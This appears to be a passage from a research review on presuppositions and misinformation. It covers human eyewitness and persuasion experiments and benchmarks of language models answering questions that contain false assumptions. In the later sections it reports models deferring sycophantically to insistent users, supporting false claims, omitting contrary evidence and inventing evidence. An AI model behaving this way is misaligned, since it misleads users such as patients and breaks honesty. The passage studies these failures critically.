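Smith and Raymond-Tremblay tested whether the misinformation effect would replicate and whether it occurs in French. They followed a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, in which the final test made people choose between what they had seen and what a question had falsely presupposed. They recruited 60 native French speakers, mostly from Quebec, and analysed the answers of 57.

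The participants watched security footage of an attempted robbery at an Australian petrol station, then answered 15 questions. For one group, four of the questions presupposed something true, as in "Did the thief touch the computer screen on the counter?" For another group, the same four presupposed something false, such as that there was a telephone on the counter. A control group read neutral versions, which asked, for example, whether the thief had touched anything on the counter. About a week later, everyone chose between the true and the false detail for each of the four questions.

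People chose the false detail 5% of the time after a true presupposition, 24% after a neutral question and 36% after a false presupposition. The true presupposition clearly reduced errors (p = 0.002), but the increase after the false one was not statistically reliable (p = 0.087).

This is a failure to confirm the effect rather than good evidence that there is none. The estimate is that a false presupposition roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, and the 95% interval runs from cutting them by almost four fifths to raising them slightly. Only 18 people were in that group, and the result varied greatly between items:

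| Detail | Wrong after a true presupposition (20 people) | Wrong after a neutral question (19 people) | Wrong after a false presupposition (18 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Object on the counter | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Covering on the thief's face | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Colour of the bin | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The false presupposition about the vehicle misled nobody, perhaps because the thief's pick-up truck was central to the robbery. Smith and Raymond-Tremblay also point out that people in the false group read four false presuppositions, so a participant who became suspicious of one may have treated the others more carefully. The two researchers suggest that language or culture could explain why their participants made fewer mistakes than those in the 1978 experiment, who erred 57% of the time after a false presupposition. But the two experiments used different events and questions,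 and people in the 1978 experiment made more mistakes in every condition.

The clear benefit of true presuppositions is hard to interpret. People who remembered nothing about the bin could still remember that the researchers had called it yellow, and pick that answer. McCloskey and Zaragoza made a similar criticism of Loftus's work in 1985. Participants may also remember what they saw but assume that whoever wrote the questions knows better. They would then be accepting the presupposition for the purposes of the test, as Bob accepted the martini, without any change to their memory. Smith and Raymond-Tremblay reply that a court doesn't care why a witness gives false evidence. That's a fair point about courts, but it doesn't settle whether presupposing creates false beliefs.

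### When the source is a lawyer or the guilty driver

If people defer to whoever wrote the questions, they should defer less when they have reason to distrust that person. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, argued that laboratory questions are odd because they seem to have no identifiable source. In ordinary life, listeners know who is speaking and can often guess why.

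In their first experiment, 106 students saw six slides of a staged collision and answered 13 questions. For two of the three groups, four questions presupposed things that weren't in the slides, such as "the bushes on the southeast corner". One of these two groups was told that a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had written the questions, and the other wasn't told who wrote them. Two days later, all the students answered direct questions such as "Did you see bushes on the southeast corner?"

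In the second experiment, 111 high school students saw the slides and then read an eyewitness account of the accident instead of answering the questions. The account came either from a bystander or from the driver who had caused the crash. It presupposed three false details: a red car, bushes that blocked the view and oily pavement. A control group read a bystander's account without these details. This time the students took the final test in the same session.

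| Experiment | No false presuppositions | False presuppositions, no reason for distrust | False presuppositions from a suspect source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, tested after two days | 11% | 24% | 14% (lawyer) |
| Eyewitness account, tested at once | 19% | 37% | 26% (driver) |

The percentages are the average shares of the missing details that students said they had seen. In both experiments, students who had no reason to distrust the source reported reliably more of these details than students in either of the other conditions. Students with a suspect source did not differ reliably from those who had read no false presuppositions, but they reported slightly more both times, so distrust may have reduced the effect without removing it.

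The instructions told students who got the lawyer's questions to "Consider the source of these questions", which is close to a warning. A lawyer also wouldn't have seen the accident, so students could have doubted the lawyer's knowledge as well as honesty. The driver is a better test of how suspected dishonesty affects students, because the driver was there and the students got no such instruction. Still, bushes and oily pavement are excuses a guilty driver would offer. Dodd and Bradshaw report only the total for all three details, so we can't tell whether students also distrusted the driver about the red car, which wouldn't excuse the accident.

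Students said "yes" to the other questions about equally often, whatever the source, which suggests that hearing about a lawyer didn't make them reluctant to say "yes" in general.

These results count against a strong form of the first view. If listeners' sense that a presupposition comes partly from their own knowledge were enough to stop them from questioning it, it shouldn't matter whether the speaker is a bystander or the guilty driver. Dodd and Bradshaw compare their findings with those of Hovland and colleagues, who had shown by 1953 that people believe a message less when they think its author has something to gain. Hovland and colleagues studied assertions, and Dodd and Bradshaw found the same effect with presuppositions.

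The experiments don't show whether presuppositions are harder to discount than assertions, because no group read the false details as assertions. They also don't show that distrust protected anyone's memory. Students with a suspect source may never have stored the falsehood in memory, or they may have remembered it and chosen not to rely on it two days later. Dodd and Bradshaw favour the first possibility, noting that the lawyer's group gave fewer "yes" answers to the misleading questions from the start, though this difference fell just short of significance.

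Much like the students who read the bystander's account, readers who regard a chatbot as a neutral source have no obvious reason to suspect a motive behind what they read.

### Advertisements that make readers fill something in

If accommodation makes people believe things, a presupposition should affect belief most when it is new to the reader. Marina Sbisà argued for this in 1999. She held that informative presuppositions persuade because they present an assumption as one readers ought to share, and that they persuade more when readers care about the topic.

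Three experiments in German, published in 2023, tested Sbisà's idea with advertisements and political statements. Each item had two sentences. The first gave context that either supported a presupposition or was neutral, and the second contained either a presupposition trigger or a matching phrase without one. Participants rated how persuasive each item was on several seven-point scales, including how trustworthy it was and how much it motivated them to buy the product or think again.

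The first experiment used "auch" ("too") in advertisements for green products. An advertisement that urges "you too" to replace plastic bottles presupposes that other people do so. The supporting context had already mentioned environmentally conscious customers, while the neutral context mentioned only the product. The second experiment used "wieder" ("again") in advertisements for remedies. The third compared factive verbs with verbs such as "claim" in statements about equal opportunities.

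| Trigger | Participants | Effect of the trigger after a neutral context | Effect after a supporting context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Auch" (too) | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 (not reliable) |
| "Wieder" (again) | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Factive verbs | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 (not reliable) |

The effects are differences in points on the seven-point scale. Triggers made an item more persuasive only after a neutral context, when readers had to accommodate the presupposition. When the context had already supplied the information, a trigger made no reliable difference or, with "wieder", made the advertisement less persuasive. The effects of "auch" and "wieder" were small, about a sixth and a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings, while the effect of factive verbs was about half a standard deviation.

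The third experiment also tracked eye movements. Readers spent an average of 3.8 seconds on sentences with factive verbs after a neutral context and 2.6 seconds after a supporting one, so the presuppositions that persuaded people most also took longer to read. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with the idea that presuppositions persuade because people process them lightly. But they accept that accommodating the presuppositions could have left readers with less attention for criticism, as Lombardi Vallauri argues.

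The experiments gave less support to the second half of Sbisà's idea. People who cared about the environment, health or feminism found the items on that topic more persuasive overall. But no experiment reliably showed that caring about the topic increased the advantage of presuppositions that needed accommodating.

None of the three comparisons tests a presupposed claim against an assertion of the same claim. Without "auch", the advertisement doesn't mention other people replacing plastic bottles. In the political statements, a writer who reports that politicians "realise" something vouches for it, while one who reports that they "claim" it doesn't. An extra reason or a firmer commitment might make a sentence more persuasive whether the writer presupposes or asserts it. This alone wouldn't explain why the context mattered, but the contexts were also flawed. The neutral context for "wieder"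 stated that a symptom was rarely a sign of the deficiency, which makes the presupposition less likely to be true as well as new.

Participants also rated the whole message, and someone can find an advertisement effective without believing what it presupposes. In the experiment on the Nazca lines, which asked about belief directly, "again" made claims less credible, though perhaps only because the sentences were negated. A message's persuasiveness is therefore not a reliable sign that people believe its presuppositions.

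### Remembering what a text contained

Other researchers have asked whether people remember a claim better when a writer asserts it. Miller and Kissine, in *Common Ground updates do not depend on how information is conveyed*, put the same information into a short story in five forms:

- asserted: "There were clothes on the seat."
- in a non-restrictive clause: "The back seat, which had clothes in it ..."
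- hinted at: "It's a bad idea to stuff your back seat with clothes."
- presupposed by a definite description: "The bundle of clothes in the back seat ..."
- presupposed by "again": "She wouldn't stuff her back seat with clothes again."

In three experiments, people recognised the information about equally often in all five forms. Miller and Kissine found this surprising because the classic theory treats asserting something and presupposing it as different ways of adding to the common ground.

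People might have recognised the clothes just from having seen the word, so Miller and Kissine included a control version with similar wording. They also considered whether people had remembered the exact sentence and worked out its presupposition only during the test. In the third experiment, few people recognised the exact wording, and the form again made little difference. People therefore seem to have taken in the information while reading.

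Masia and colleagues got a different result with tweets by Italian politicians. They analysed the answers of 117 Italian speakers, who read 42 slightly adapted tweets, a third of them fillers. Some tweets presupposed a claim with a definite description, such as "the approval of the superbonus by the government", and others with the verb "continue". In matching versions, the writer asserted the claim instead, as in "The government approved the superbonus". After each tweet, participants rated how certain they were that it had contained the information.

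| Trigger | Chance of a "certainly yes" when presupposed | Chance of a "certainly yes" when asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | 54% | 86% |
| "Continue" | 61% | 53% |

These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, in which the difference between the two triggers was very reliable (p < 0.001). People were much less certain about claims presupposed by definite descriptions than about asserted claims, but slightly more certain about claims presupposed by "continue" than about asserted ones.

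Masia and colleagues attribute the difference to topic and focus. Their definite descriptions were subjects placed before the verb, where readers expect the topic. "Continue" was part of what the sentence reported about its subject, so readers may have attended to it more. The researchers argue that if presupposition alone explained the results, both triggers should have had the same effect.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the test, which always presented the claim as an assertion. For the superbonus, readers of the asserted version had just seen nearly the same sentence, whereas readers of the presupposed version had to turn a noun phrase into a statement. For "continue", the test added "in the past", which was in neither version of the tweet. Masia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have confused people looking for a word-for-word match. Readers who took the test literally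 would therefore produce something like the pattern in the table even if they had processed the presuppositions carefully. The asserted versions with "continue" were also clumsy, as in "has postponed and is postponing".

Miller and Kissine took more care to separate the information from its wording, so their result is the better guide to whether people take in presupposed information. But finding similar rates doesn't rule out a small difference unless the experiment is large enough to detect one.

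### Why the results conflict

Miller and Kissine's finding fits that of Baker and Wagner, whose students questioned fewer errors in subordinate clauses than in main clauses but later recognised both about as often. The form of a claim can therefore affect how well people check it without affecting whether they remember reading it. Neither Miller and Kissine's study nor Masia and colleagues' can show whether people believed what they remembered, because Miller and Kissine's readers had no reason to doubt that there were clothes on the seat, and Masia and colleagues asked only what was in the tweet.

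Participants in the eyewitness experiments had grounds for doubt because they had seen the film or the slides. These experiments are therefore better suited to testing belief, but answers to their final questions could reflect either belief or trust in the questioner. The experiments also compare a false presupposition with a neutral or direct question, or with no mention of the detail. These comparisons can show that presuppositions misinform people, but not whether assertions would have misinformed them as much.

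The studies also differ in timing. Masia and colleagues tested people seconds after each tweet, whereas Loftus waited a week, long enough for people to forget where they had learned about a barn. Giunta and colleagues did compare presupposed claims with asserted ones, and their one-week results suggest that some of the difference between the two kinds of claim lasts.

An experiment that could settle the matter would first show participants a film, so that they had evidence of their own. They would then read an account in which a witness asserted some false details, presupposed others using several different triggers, and omitted the rest. The details would rotate through these three conditions across participants. Each detail would have to be equally relevant to the question the witness was answering, to meet the sceptics' objection about at-issueness. Half the participants would have a reason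 to distrust the witness.

A week later, the researchers would tell everyone that the account contained errors and pay them for correct answers about the film, which would remove most of the reason to defer to the account. Participants would say whether each detail was in the account and whether it was in the film. On the first view, people should remember asserted and presupposed details from the account equally well, but say that more of the presupposed ones were in the film. If the sceptics are right, whether a detail was asserted or presupposed should not affect either answer. If people merely accept presuppositions for the sake of the conversation, they should remember reading about the barn but know that they never saw one.

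## False assumptions that language models take over from the question

In the experiments so far, someone else supplied the falsehood that the reader saw. A chatbot user, however, may introduce it by asking a question that presupposes something false. If the model bases its answer on that assumption, the user reads an answer that presupposes the same falsehood.

### Three replies to one question

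Suppose a user asks, "Why can't I see the moon of Venus with my binoculars?" A model could correct the assumption, repeat it, or answer without doing either:

- Correcting it: "Venus has no moon, so there is nothing to see. Try Jupiter, which has four moons that binoculars can show."
- Repeating it: "Most binoculars magnify only seven to ten times. To look for the moon of Venus, use a telescope on a steady tripod."
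- Doing neither: "Most binoculars magnify only seven to ten times, which is too little for faint objects beside a bright planet. A telescope will show you more."

The reply that repeats the assumption has no false main clause, because its first sentence is true and its second is advice, which can't be true or false. The only error is in the definite description "the moon of Venus". Even "You can't see the moon of Venus with binoculars" is true in a sense, because nobody can see a moon that doesn't exist, but it still conveys that Venus has one. If the user asks who discovered the moon of Venus, however, a model that answers the question as asked has to name somebody, so its main clause is false too.

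The last reply contains no errors, but it doesn't object to the user's mention of the moon of Venus. The user may take this as agreement from a source that seems knowledgeable.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Cancer-Myth*. A user writes that their mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions say nobody will treat it at this stage, and asks what to expect. The model replies that if the family has decided against treatment because of the advanced stage, the focus will probably be on keeping her comfortable. It then describes palliative and hospice care. The advice is reasonable for a family that has made this decision, but the reply doesn't mention that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

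Researchers who test models on questions with false assumptions usually count a reply as a failure whether it repeats the assumption or just ignores it. Their failure rates therefore measure how often models leave the assumption uncorrected. The share of replies that repeat the assumption must be lower, and most studies don't report it separately.

### Questions from a Reddit forum

*CREPE* (2023) gives an early estimate of how often people ask questions that contain false assumptions. Yu, Min and colleagues labelled 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked how power plants store current, and the most popular comment answered that they don't.

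Annotators used these comments to avoid researching every topic. They read each question with its most upvoted comment, discarded subjective questions and those about personal experience, and decided whether the comment identified a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote the presupposition and a correction. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 75% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

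A quarter of the questions in the test set had a false presupposition, but the share varies widely with the definition and the source. Another team found 10% on the same forum because it didn't count questions that the comment had only partly rejected. Yu and colleagues put the share at under 5% in a widely used set of search-engine questions, probably because its makers had filtered the questions heavily.

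In a sample of 50 Reddit questions with false presuppositions, only 6% wrongly presupposed that something existed, as the question about the moon of Venus does. More often, the user was mistaken about a property or a cause. Someone who asks how martial artists break cement blocks without breaking their hands probably assumes that the blocks are strong, but no single word in the question triggers that assumption. Yu and colleagues use "presupposition" broadly, for whatever the asker must have believed in order to ask. Most later benchmarks do the same, so they test how models handle users' mistaken beliefs more than how models handle presupposition triggers.

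The models of the time had to detect whether a question contained a false presupposition, then write the presupposition and its correction. The best systems combined a Wikipedia search with a language model. They found presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether these were true, largely because the search often missed the right passage. They did better when the question stated the mistaken claim fairly openly than when it only implied it.

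### German politicians at the wrong conference

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested presuppositions in the linguists' narrower sense. They wrote 1,104 yes-or-no questions in German, each presupposing that a party leader had done something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the right-wing AfD resented the fact that its leader, Tino Chrupalla, had held a language course at the centre-right CDU's conference.

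The researchers varied four features of the questions:

- Trigger: 23 triggers of seven types, including factive verbs such as "resent", change-of-state verbs such as "stop", possessives, quantifiers and clauses of time.
- Linguistic context: a plain question, a negated one ("Did the audience not applaud after ...?") or one with a modal word such as "possibly".
- Likelihood: something people normally do at party conferences, such as giving a speech, or something odd, such as karaoke or a magic show.
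- Parties: eight pairings of four parties, some close in their politics and some far apart.

Each model answered every question three times, which gave 3,312 replies per model. Seven annotators sorted the replies by hand. A reply counted as rejecting the presupposition if it said the presupposition was false or made clear what had really happened. It counted as accommodating the presupposition if it answered the question as asked or referred to the event as real. Vague or off-topic replies counted as imprecise. The annotators agreed well.

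| Model | Rejected | Accommodated | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.08% | 9.96% | 5.96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.55% | 50.03% | 34.42% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.44% | 91.51% | 6.05% |

(The paper's running text gives Llama a rejection rate of 50.05%, but this must be a slip, since it doesn't fit the detailed results.)

The likelihood of the event mattered most. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the odd events but only 74% of the ordinary ones, much as people question unlikely presuppositions but not ordinary ones. It also rejected over 91% of the presuppositions when the AfD was paired with the CDU or the left-wing Die Linke, but only 70% when Die Linke was paired with the centre-left SPD, a more similar party. This suggests that GPT-4o relied on how plausible an event sounded. Llama's rejection rate also rose for odd events, but only from 11% to 20%.

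The type of trigger had less consistent effects. GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for change-of-state verbs, though much of the gap for possessives came from imprecise replies. Llama did worst with particles and best with possessives, the trigger GPT-4o rejected least often. Trigger type had little effect once the researchers accounted for the other features. People also respond differently to different triggers, but nobody gave them these questions for comparison. Linguistic context made no difference to GPT-4o, but Llama rejected 21% of presuppositions in plain questions and only 9% in questions with a modal word.

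Some replies were hard to classify. Asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when the left-wing politician Janine Wissler stopped her magic show at the AfD conference, Llama answered that there was no evidence of applause. The annotators counted this as accommodation, which is defensible because the reply disputes the applause but not the magic show.

The experiment can't show that presupposing the event made models more likely to accept it, because none of the prompts had the user assert the event instead. The three models are also old now, dating from 2024, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were small even then.

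### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could give them a chance to notice a false assumption. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) reports a test of this with about 13,000 claims. Most came from a game in which players wrote claims based on Wikipedia to fool one another, and the rest were about health or science. Some were true, some false and a few mixed.

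The researchers put each claim into five questions of increasing insistence. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile:

- Neutral: the user asks the model to verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile.
- Mild: the user has heard that it is, and asks to know more.
- Unequivocal: the user calls this widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- Writing request: the user claims to have credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
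- Writing demand: the user orders a comprehensive report confirming it.

A language model wrote most of the questions. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. Its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts well, but it was also one of the models tested. The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected with reasoning on, and the averages with reasoning on and off (or at minimum, for GPT-5 Mini).

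| Model | Neutral | Mild | Unequivocal | Writing request | Writing demand | Average, reasoning on | Average, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 69% | 63% | 50% | 30% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 71% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 71% | 67% | 61% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 61% | 73% | 72% |
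| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 59% | 74% | 69% |

Reasoning raised the average share of false claims that each model challenged by 2 to 13 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% unchallenged. Sathyanathan and colleagues describe these claims as false presuppositions, but the averages include neutral questions, which don't presuppose the claims. Without those questions, the models left about 29% to 47% unchallenged.

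With reasoning, replies also took a side more often, so the mistaken ones could be more convincing. The researchers read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model had picked out supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always in reply to a writing request or demand.

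The study is better evidence about insistent users than about presupposition. Someone who writes "It is widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" is asserting the claim, not presupposing it, and a model might follow a demand for a report even if the claim is false. The mild questions are closer to ordinary conversation, and the models left between 21% and 31% of the false claims in them unchallenged.

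### Patients with mistaken beliefs

In Zhu and colleagues' research on cancer, the problem first showed up when three specialists rated answers to 25 patients' questions on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13, and the medical social workers who had originally answered the questions averaged 3.20. But the specialists noticed that the models often answered without correcting a patient's misunderstanding.

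Zhu and colleagues then collected 994 common myths about cancer and had language models turn them into patients' questions. In separate runs for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they kept the questions that the model failed to handle and used them as examples for writing more. Doctors checked 888 of the remaining questions and approved 585.

Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false assumptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. These rates are low partly because each question was chosen after one of three models had failed it, and GPT-4o had failed more of the original candidates than the other two combined. Some questions also arguably contain no false assumption. One user plans regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he should have them. A good reply is supposed to point out that melanoma can also start in places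 a dermatologist doesn't usually examine, such as the eyes. That is useful to know, but asking about skin checks hardly presupposes that melanoma can't start elsewhere.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 of the cancer questions and on other benchmarks. A reply received the top score if it clearly called the assumption false and explained why, and the bottom score if it ignored or reinforced the assumption.

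| Benchmark | Questions | Fully corrected | Fully corrected with web search | Ignored or reinforced, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | Patients' questions that earlier models had failed | 29% | 29% | 69% |
| CREPE | Questions from Reddit | 70% | 70% | 26% |
| Syn-QA² | Database facts with the names swapped | 76% | 89% | 24% |

The last benchmark includes questions such as which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies, including its own. The researchers compared its scores with those of three graduate students on other benchmarks and found them at least as reliable as a student's, but they didn't check its scores on the cancer questions, which require medical expertise.

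The same model can therefore score poorly or fairly well depending on who chose the questions. Four small open models did far worse on the cancer set, fully correcting between 1% and 6% of the false assumptions. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, which could have a good deal higher correction rates.

### Ignorance, inattention or deference

If a question mentions "the moon of Venus" and a model doesn't correct it, the model may not know that Venus has no moon, may know this but not apply it, or may be deferring to the user. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly when asked about it directly. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better sources would help a model that doesn't know the fact, but they wouldn't stop a model from deferring to the user.

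Some benchmarks focus on whether a model recognises what it doesn't know. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made up the names by recombining words and word fragments from real ones, then removed any that appeared in a web-scale collection of text. Each question presupposes that the thing it names exists, and since there is nothing to know about it, a model has to recognise that it can't answer.

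Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failures in the Sphinx experiment. With reasoning on, the models rejected 79% to 85% of the false claims in neutral questions, which roughly measure what each model knows. They rejected the same claims less often when the wording was mild (by 5 to 10 percentage points) or unequivocal (by 8 to 15 points). The models therefore failed to reject some claims that they could reject in neutral questions when the user seemed to believe them. More insistent wording also made models agree with true claims more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 80% of true claims in neutral questions and 91% when the user demanded a report.

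The drop could come from inattention or from deference. A user who asks for more about the Sphinx hasn't asked where it is, so the model may not check, much as people answer "two" to the Moses question. The written reasoning gives some support to deference. In 57% of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues examined, the model expressed doubt before supporting the claim anyway, and it did so more often when the user was more insistent. But expressing doubt doesn't show that the model knew the claim was false, and in most of these cases it also made small factual errors while assembling its evidence.

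Deferring to users in this way is called sycophancy, and it probably comes partly from training that rewards models for replies people like. A news release from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, describes a study in which models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, although they had the information they needed. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the failures, but a model that complies with an illogical request may be following instructions rather than accepting the user's assumption.

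Wang and colleagues tested models' knowledge more directly by taking the presuppositions out of the questions and asking whether each one was true or false. Without search or extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash correctly labeled 93% of the false presuppositions in the cancer questions as false. It had fully corrected only 29% of them in conversation, so it seems to have had most of the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

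The model called 93% of the false presuppositions false, but it also called 67% of the true ones false. A model that always answered "false" would score 100% on the false presuppositions, so the 93% is weak evidence that the model has accurate information about cancer. Some of the presuppositions labeled "true" are also doubtful, because no doctor checked them one by one. For example, a well-informed checker might reject the presupposition that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy to treat breast cancer.

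The results for the swapped names are easier to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash called 92% of the false presuppositions false and accepted 74% of the true ones, so it could usually tell them apart. When answering normally, it fully corrected 76% of the false ones. Some of the 16-point gap is probably due to the model not using what it knew, but some is due to its bias towards answering "false". Web search raised the correction rate to 89%, so the model may also have lacked some of the facts. Search made no difference on the cancer questions, which suggests that missing facts weren't the problem there, unless the model failed to search for the right thing.

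None of these tests separates all three causes for individual questions. Researchers could rule out ignorance by counting only the claims that a model rejects when asked about them neutrally, as Baker and Wagner did with their students. To separate inattention from deference, they could attribute the assumption to somebody the user distrusts. This should make the model correct the assumption more often if it was deferring to the user, but not if it was failing to check.

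### What happens when a model looks for false assumptions

If models often know the fact and fail to use it, telling them to check should help. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. When Gemini 3 Flash first had to decide whether a question contained a false assumption and then answer accordingly, it fully corrected 92% of the false assumptions in the cancer questions, up from 29%. But it also wrongly found a false assumption in 94% of the questions that had none.

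In a more careful method, a program repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that scored best on practice questions. When the practice set contained only questions with false assumptions, the model again objected to too many sound questions. After sound questions were added to the set, the model fully corrected 50% of the false assumptions and still answered 96% of the sound questions normally. This is better evidence that the model had knowledge it wasn't using, because indiscriminate objections can't explain the improvement. The instructions may still have included some facts about cancer from the practice questions.

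The 2026 version of *Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about prompting. Their remedy led models to find false assumptions in 41% of sound questions, which also serves patients badly, and lowered performance on other medical benchmarks by a relative 10%.

### From test questions to ordinary use

Failure rates on questions chosen for their false assumptions overstate how often models fail this way in ordinary use, where most questions have none. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and judged that about 13% contained a false assumption. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The annotators agreed on 85% of the labels. They skipped questions that required expertise to judge, so the share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law.

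If 13% of questions contain a false assumption and a model ignores or reinforces 26% of these, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the Reddit questions, then about 3% of its answers leave a false assumption uncorrected. The figure would be about 9% if the model did so 69% of the time, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the cancer questions. Both figures are rough illustrations, since nobody has measured how often models correct the false assumptions in the WildChat questions. They also leave out errors that a model introduces unprompted. Only some of the uncorrected answers would mention something like "the moon of Venus", because the calculation also counts answers that don't mention the assumption at all.

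## How often models put their own errors in the background, and who catches them

A model can also mention "the moon of Venus" when the user's question contained no mistake. To find out how often models put such errors in the background, researchers would have to mark the false claims in a large set of AI answers and record whether each was asserted, presupposed or in a subordinate clause. Nobody appears to have published such a count, but a rough estimate is possible from separate evidence on how models write, where their false words fall, and how well software and people catch them.

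### How much AI writing puts in the background

Models trained to answer questions tend to pack claims into noun phrases and subordinate clauses. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, using 66 linguistic features. After they removed texts that any model had refused or barely continued, 8,290 remained.

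GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. For example, it wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The main clause asserts only that Bryan dances around the ring. The participial clauses add, as background, that he is agile and that he avoids the blows.

GPT-4o also used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. These can turn an assertion into a presupposition. "Venus captured an asteroid" asserts the capture, whereas "Venus's capture of an asteroid surprised astronomers" takes it for granted.

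Reinhart and colleagues found the same preferences in all four models that had instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Two versions of Llama 3 without this training were much closer to human rates, so instruction tuning probably causes most of the difference. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Models also write differently from people when they aren't continuing somebody else's text. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) described writing situations to seven open models, including news reports, instructions and conversations. The basic version of the test gave the models no example. The models' writing differed from human writing in every kind of text on a combined measure of 67 linguistic features, and larger models weren't consistently closer to human writing. The combined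 measure doesn't show whether the models put more claims in the background, though.

Two other studies found that model-written text has more of the constructions that can hold background claims. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports more adverbial clauses in model-written science. Some of these are clauses of time, which are presupposition triggers. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written by models had 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written by people. An adjective can add a background claim, as "icy" does in "the icy moon of Venus".

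A style full of nouns may also give readers less to disagree with. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) points out that a noun such as "snow" or a name such as "John Kennedy" can't be true or false. Neither can "the moon of Venus", even though Venus has no moon.

But these studies count constructions, and the number of background claims may not rise at the same rate. A nominalisation such as "pollution" often contains no particular claim. The ratios also don't show what share of claims is in the background. If one human sentence in fifty had a participial clause, for example, GPT-4o's rate would still be only about one in ten. Human writers may also put similar information in other background constructions. The texts were mostly stories, articles and conversations, not answers to users' questions. None came from the flagship models of autumn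 2026. AI answers probably contain more background claims than comparable human writing, but nobody knows how many more.

### Where the errors fall

Several datasets mark the exact words in a model's text that are false or that the evidence doesn't support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six of them, with 6,461 examples in total. About 4% of the words were marked when models answered questions from a supplied document, and about 23% in biographies that a model wrote from memory. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets used different models and different rules for marking errors.

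Each entry in the collection has a question, any supporting material, the model's response and the marked words, but no record of whether those words were in a main clause, a subordinate clause or a presupposition. Researchers could add this, but grammar software alone wouldn't be enough. *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) gives an example from one of the datasets. Asked what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, the model answered that she won a silver medal at the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing. The definite description "the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing" has a true presupposition, because those games took place. The error is in asserting that she won a medal there. A program that counted every marked word inside a definite description as a presupposed error would misclassify this error.

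Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, come closest to counting errors by position, though they defined position by word order, not grammar. They divided 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short units, such as dates, places and phrases, and labelled 15% of them false. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words.

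Sentences in a biography often begin with "he" or the person's name, which the user supplied, and end with a new date, place or job. Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" as correct, which lowers the error rate for the beginnings of sentences. They found that 36% of numbers and 13% of people's names were false. If sentences usually begin with their topic and end with their main point, the results suggest that ChatGPT made fewer errors in what it took for granted than in what it asserted.

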